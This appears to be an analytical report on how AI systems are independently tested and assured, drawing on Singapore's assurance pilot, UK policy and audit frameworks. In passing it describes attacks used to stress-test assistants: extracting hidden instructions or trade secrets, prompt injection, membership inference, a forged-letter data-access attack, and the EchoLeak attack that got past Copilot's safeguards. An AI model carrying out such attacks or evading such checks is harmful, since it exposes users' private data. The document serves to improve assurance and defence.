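Organisations that hire assessors seem mainly to ask whether an AI system gives accurate answers, and much less often whether it leaks data or withstands attack. The clearest evidence comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

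### Which risks the Singapore pilot tested

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers had time for only some of them. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) gives these totals.

| Risk | Projects that tested it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
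| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate data disclosure | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

At least 11 of the 17 projects tested neither security nor data disclosure. One possible reason is that 12 of the applications were for an organisation's own staff, who may seem less threatening than the public.

Seven projects used red-teaming, though not always to test security. At Changi Airport, testers used it to see how a chatbot responded in six areas of content safety. At a manufacturer, testers tried to make an internal chatbot reveal trade secrets or its hidden instructions. A hospital whose supplier says it has "red-teamed" an assistant should therefore ask what the testers tried to make the assistant do.

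In one of the two health projects, Softserve tested a Changi General Hospital tool that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up. Softserve checked the final summary, the facts the model had extracted along the way, and the recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. Checking intermediate steps would also help with privacy. An assessor could log which records the imaginary hospital's assistant opens, and so catch it reading the wrong patient's file even when the reply looks harmless.

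### What the testers found hard

Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Five reported that confidentiality, privacy or security constraints limited testers' access to data, the applications' built-in instructions and sometimes the applications themselves. Four lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and three had trouble repeating their results because the same input could produce different answers.

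Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A guest article in the pilot's report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, claims that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. This is much too optimistic. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

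and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. Only two testers in the pilot used tens of thousands of test cases or more.

Larger tests need automatic marking, and 14 testers used a language model as the judge. This is reasonable for judging tone, but it can work badly for rare leaks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies reveal personal data. A judge that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless replies would produce about 100 false alarms. A simple search for invented records that the tester planted beforehand would be cheaper and more reliable, though it would miss paraphrased leaks.

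The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what assessors did but not how many applications failed. The participants were volunteers, and the testing firms had a commercial reason to show their work at its best. Some firms were reluctant, for understandable commercial reasons, to publish details of their attack methods, which leaves readers unable to judge whether a failed attack was any good.

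### Singapore's sandbox and accredited testers

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It covers leaks and attacks more than the pilot did. In *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation asks participants to consider data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, and gives data disclosure as an example of a risk on which it wanted new projects. Test results remain confidential, and participants receive no certificate.

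The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. This total probably includes the 17 from the original pilot, since the latest group contained 13 projects. The new projects included a chatbot that gives junior doctors at Changi General Hospital guidance on diagnosis and doses.

In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Applicants undergo technical, operational and financial evaluations, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). The foundation's *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme* refers to competence in "their accredited AI testing services", which suggests that accreditation covers particular services. A firm could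 be very good at finding false statements in summaries without ever having run a membership inference test, so the hospital should check which services the firm's accreditation covers.

On the same day, IMDA announced a starter kit for testing agents. The kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, whether it respected its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. A tester who followed it would have a good chance of noticing the forged-letter attack, because the search for another patient's record would appear in the logs. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work, so there is little published experience of such tests.

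### Interviews and maturity scores

The Singapore pilot required technical tests and excluded checks of management processes. The prototype that Kim and colleagues published in 2026 covers both. It has four parts:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each group, from managers to the people the system affects
- a *maturity matrix*, which rates the process and its results against best practice
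- a template for the assessor's report, including recommendations.

The assessor also examines data, models and experimental results. To assess the hospital's privacy and security, the assessor might ask the company who can change labels, ask the nurses how they check drafts, and then look at the access logs and attack tests. Interviews are a good way to find duties that nobody has taken on. For example, the company and the hospital may each believe that the other deletes old messages.

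But some people will hide problems, and others won't know about them. The contractor who mislabelled scans won't mention it. An engineer may sincerely but wrongly say that the assistant opens only one patient's record. A maturity score has a similar weakness. A company that attacks its assistant every month, records the results and fixes each fault has a mature process, but its attacks may all come from an old list that any competent attacker would ignore.

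Kim and colleagues acknowledge they don't try to show that better processes cause better outcomes. They rely instead on the widely accepted premise that how people design and govern a system shapes how it behaves. That is plausible, but the hospital can't infer from it how much safer a high-scoring system is.

Kim and colleagues tried their prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance. They found encouraging early evidence that the prototype is usable and identifies problems specific to each system. But they ran both trials of a prototype they had designed, and the experts judged how useful it seemed. Neither method can show how many problems the prototype misses. Measuring that would require planting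 known faults in a system and seeing whether independent assessors found them. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

### Continuous automated assurance

An interview or test describes a system at one point in time, but an agent's tools and permissions may change the next day. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose checking systems continuously, as security teams already do with computer networks. TAIP links each legal or policy requirement to a claim, then to a risk, a control and a source of evidence. Software turns the evidence into pass or fail results and combines them into ratings for each claim, each system and the whole organisation.

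The hospital could, for example, run an automated check every hour that tries to open another patient's record through the assistant's search tool. If an engineer widened the tool's permissions by mistake, the hospital would know within an hour, whereas an annual audit might take months to find the error.

The rule for combining results matters a great deal. Suppose there are 200 checks. If the system's rating is the share that pass, a system that shows patients each other's records but passes everything else scores 99.5%. If one failure is enough to fail the system, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly good system fails

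$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$$

of the time. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warning. Some checks clearly have to count for more than others, and a person has to decide which.

The evidence for TAIP is still thin. Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks on a benchmark they had developed themselves and found that none was ready for continuous assurance. They rated TAIP "posture-ready" on the same benchmark. They also mapped Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot to demonstrate how claims, evidence and ratings fit together. Neither exercise measures how often TAIP would catch a real failure or raise a false alarm.

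The EchoLeak attack got past all three of Copilot's safeguards. A monitor that checked only whether the safeguards were switched on would have passed all three. Continuous assurance therefore still needs people to invent new attacks, which the software can then repeat.

### A survey of tests that missed failures

Surveys can reach far more organisations than a pilot, but they depend on what respondents notice and are willing to admit. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, November 2026) cites surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Between 42% and 52% of companies that test AI before release said they had shipped an agent or language-model feature in the past 12 months that passed internal tests and later failed in use. In the October survey the figure was 42%, and about half of those failures reached customers.

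Kota quotes the percentages without giving a sample size or naming a sponsor. With 100 respondents, 42% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the difference between 42% and 52% might be chance. Even with a larger sample, the percentages could be misleading if the companies that chose to answer were unusual.

A bigger problem is that the survey question is worded to cover whether a company had at least one failure, which depends on how much the company releases as well as how well it tests. If tests wrongly pass 10% of features and a company ships five a year, it has a 41% chance of at least one failure. If they wrongly pass only 1% and it ships 50, the chance is 39%. The second company's error rate is a tenth of the first's, but their survey results would hardly differ.

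The survey also found that 24% of respondents let agents push changes into live systems without human review, and these respondents reported far more failures that testing had missed. Human review may well prevent failures, but companies that skip it may also release more changes or use agents for riskier work.

Kota takes the survey results as a sign that a system can pass a complete privacy checklist and still violate privacy. That is surely true, but EchoLeak is better evidence for it. The survey counted failures of every kind, so a feature that crashed would count as much as one that leaked a diagnosis.

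Kota's suggestions for testing are more useful than the percentages. One is a test of whether a company respects people's refusal to let it train on their data. The tester creates similar events just before and just after the refusal, then looks for them in every export and list of data eligible for training. An on-screen message saying "your choice has been saved" doesn't show whether the data was excluded from those lists. The tester repeats the check whenever a relevant part of the system changes. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the photo app Everalbum shows why the check should also cover models. The commission alleged that Everalbum had kept photos after users deactivated their accounts, and its order required the company to delete the affected content and the models developed with it.

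### How much access assessors need

According to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), assurance firms often say they can't do their work properly without more access to information. Their clients worry about trade secrets such as training data, and about exposing themselves to security and privacy risks by sharing more than an assessor needs.

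Both sides have a point, and the right amount of access depends on the test.

| What the assessor gets | What it makes possible | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Prompt injection trials, extraction by prompting, evasion by trial and error or transfer, simple membership inference | Somebody copying the model's behaviour |
| A test copy of the surrounding software, with its logs | Trying every forbidden action, and checking which records the assistant opens | Revealing how the defences work |
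| The model's weights | Gradient-based evasion, calculating the probability of a particular sentence, most searches for backdoor triggers | Theft of the model |
| The training data | Looking for altered labels and repeated personal details, and choosing known members for a membership test | Exposure of personal data |
| A role in training | Planting markers, training matched comparison models, checking a differential-privacy claim | Delay, cost and most of the risks above |

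Queries alone are clearly not enough to check several of these claims. For instance, Banaei and colleagues' membership test found little without a closely matched comparison model. In a smaller example from the Singapore pilot, Advai improved its attacks on a fact-checking agent because it knew how each step of the agent passed work to the next.

Assessors don't always need more access to the model, though. They can't tell from the weights whether the hospital's search tool has too many permissions. A test copy of the hospital's software containing invented patients would be more useful for checking this, and it would expose no real patient's data.

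The owners' concerns justify controlling what assessors can take away more than they justify refusing the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which let outsiders evaluate a system inside a protected environment. The assessor's program could run there on the company's data and weights and release only agreed results. The assessor would still need proof that the model in the enclave is the one the hospital uses. Someone would also have to check the results before release, because a list of the ten patients most exposed to membership inference would reveal who was in the training data.

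### The UK market for assurance

The roadmap estimates that the UK had 524 companies in AI assurance in 2024, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy and employed about 12,500 people. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of this. DSIT says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The government that made this forecast wanted to promote the industry and has since left office.

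A hospital looking for an assessor in this market would have trouble telling good firms from bad ones. When DSIT published the roadmap in September 2025, certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

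Skilled people were scarce too. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the client's own field, and few people know all four. Research for DSIT by the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. Testing the hospital's classifier and assistant properly would probably take a team with specialists in both privacy attacks and security.

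DSIT considered quality marks for individual professionals, assurance processes and whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two, and it warned that certifying a process could suggest a consensus that didn't exist. Singapore began accrediting firms 13 months later. Its scheme gives buyers some basis for choosing a firm now, but DSIT's warning applies particularly to privacy and security tests, where researchers still regularly break defences that had passed earlier tests.

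The UK's plan also included an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to develop professional standards, a list of the skills assessors need and guidance on their access to information. By June 2026 the consortium had begun to divide the work, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, a trade association. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on professional standards, and techUK leads an industry advisory group. techUK also reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence and that insurers are considering assurance when they decide what to cover.
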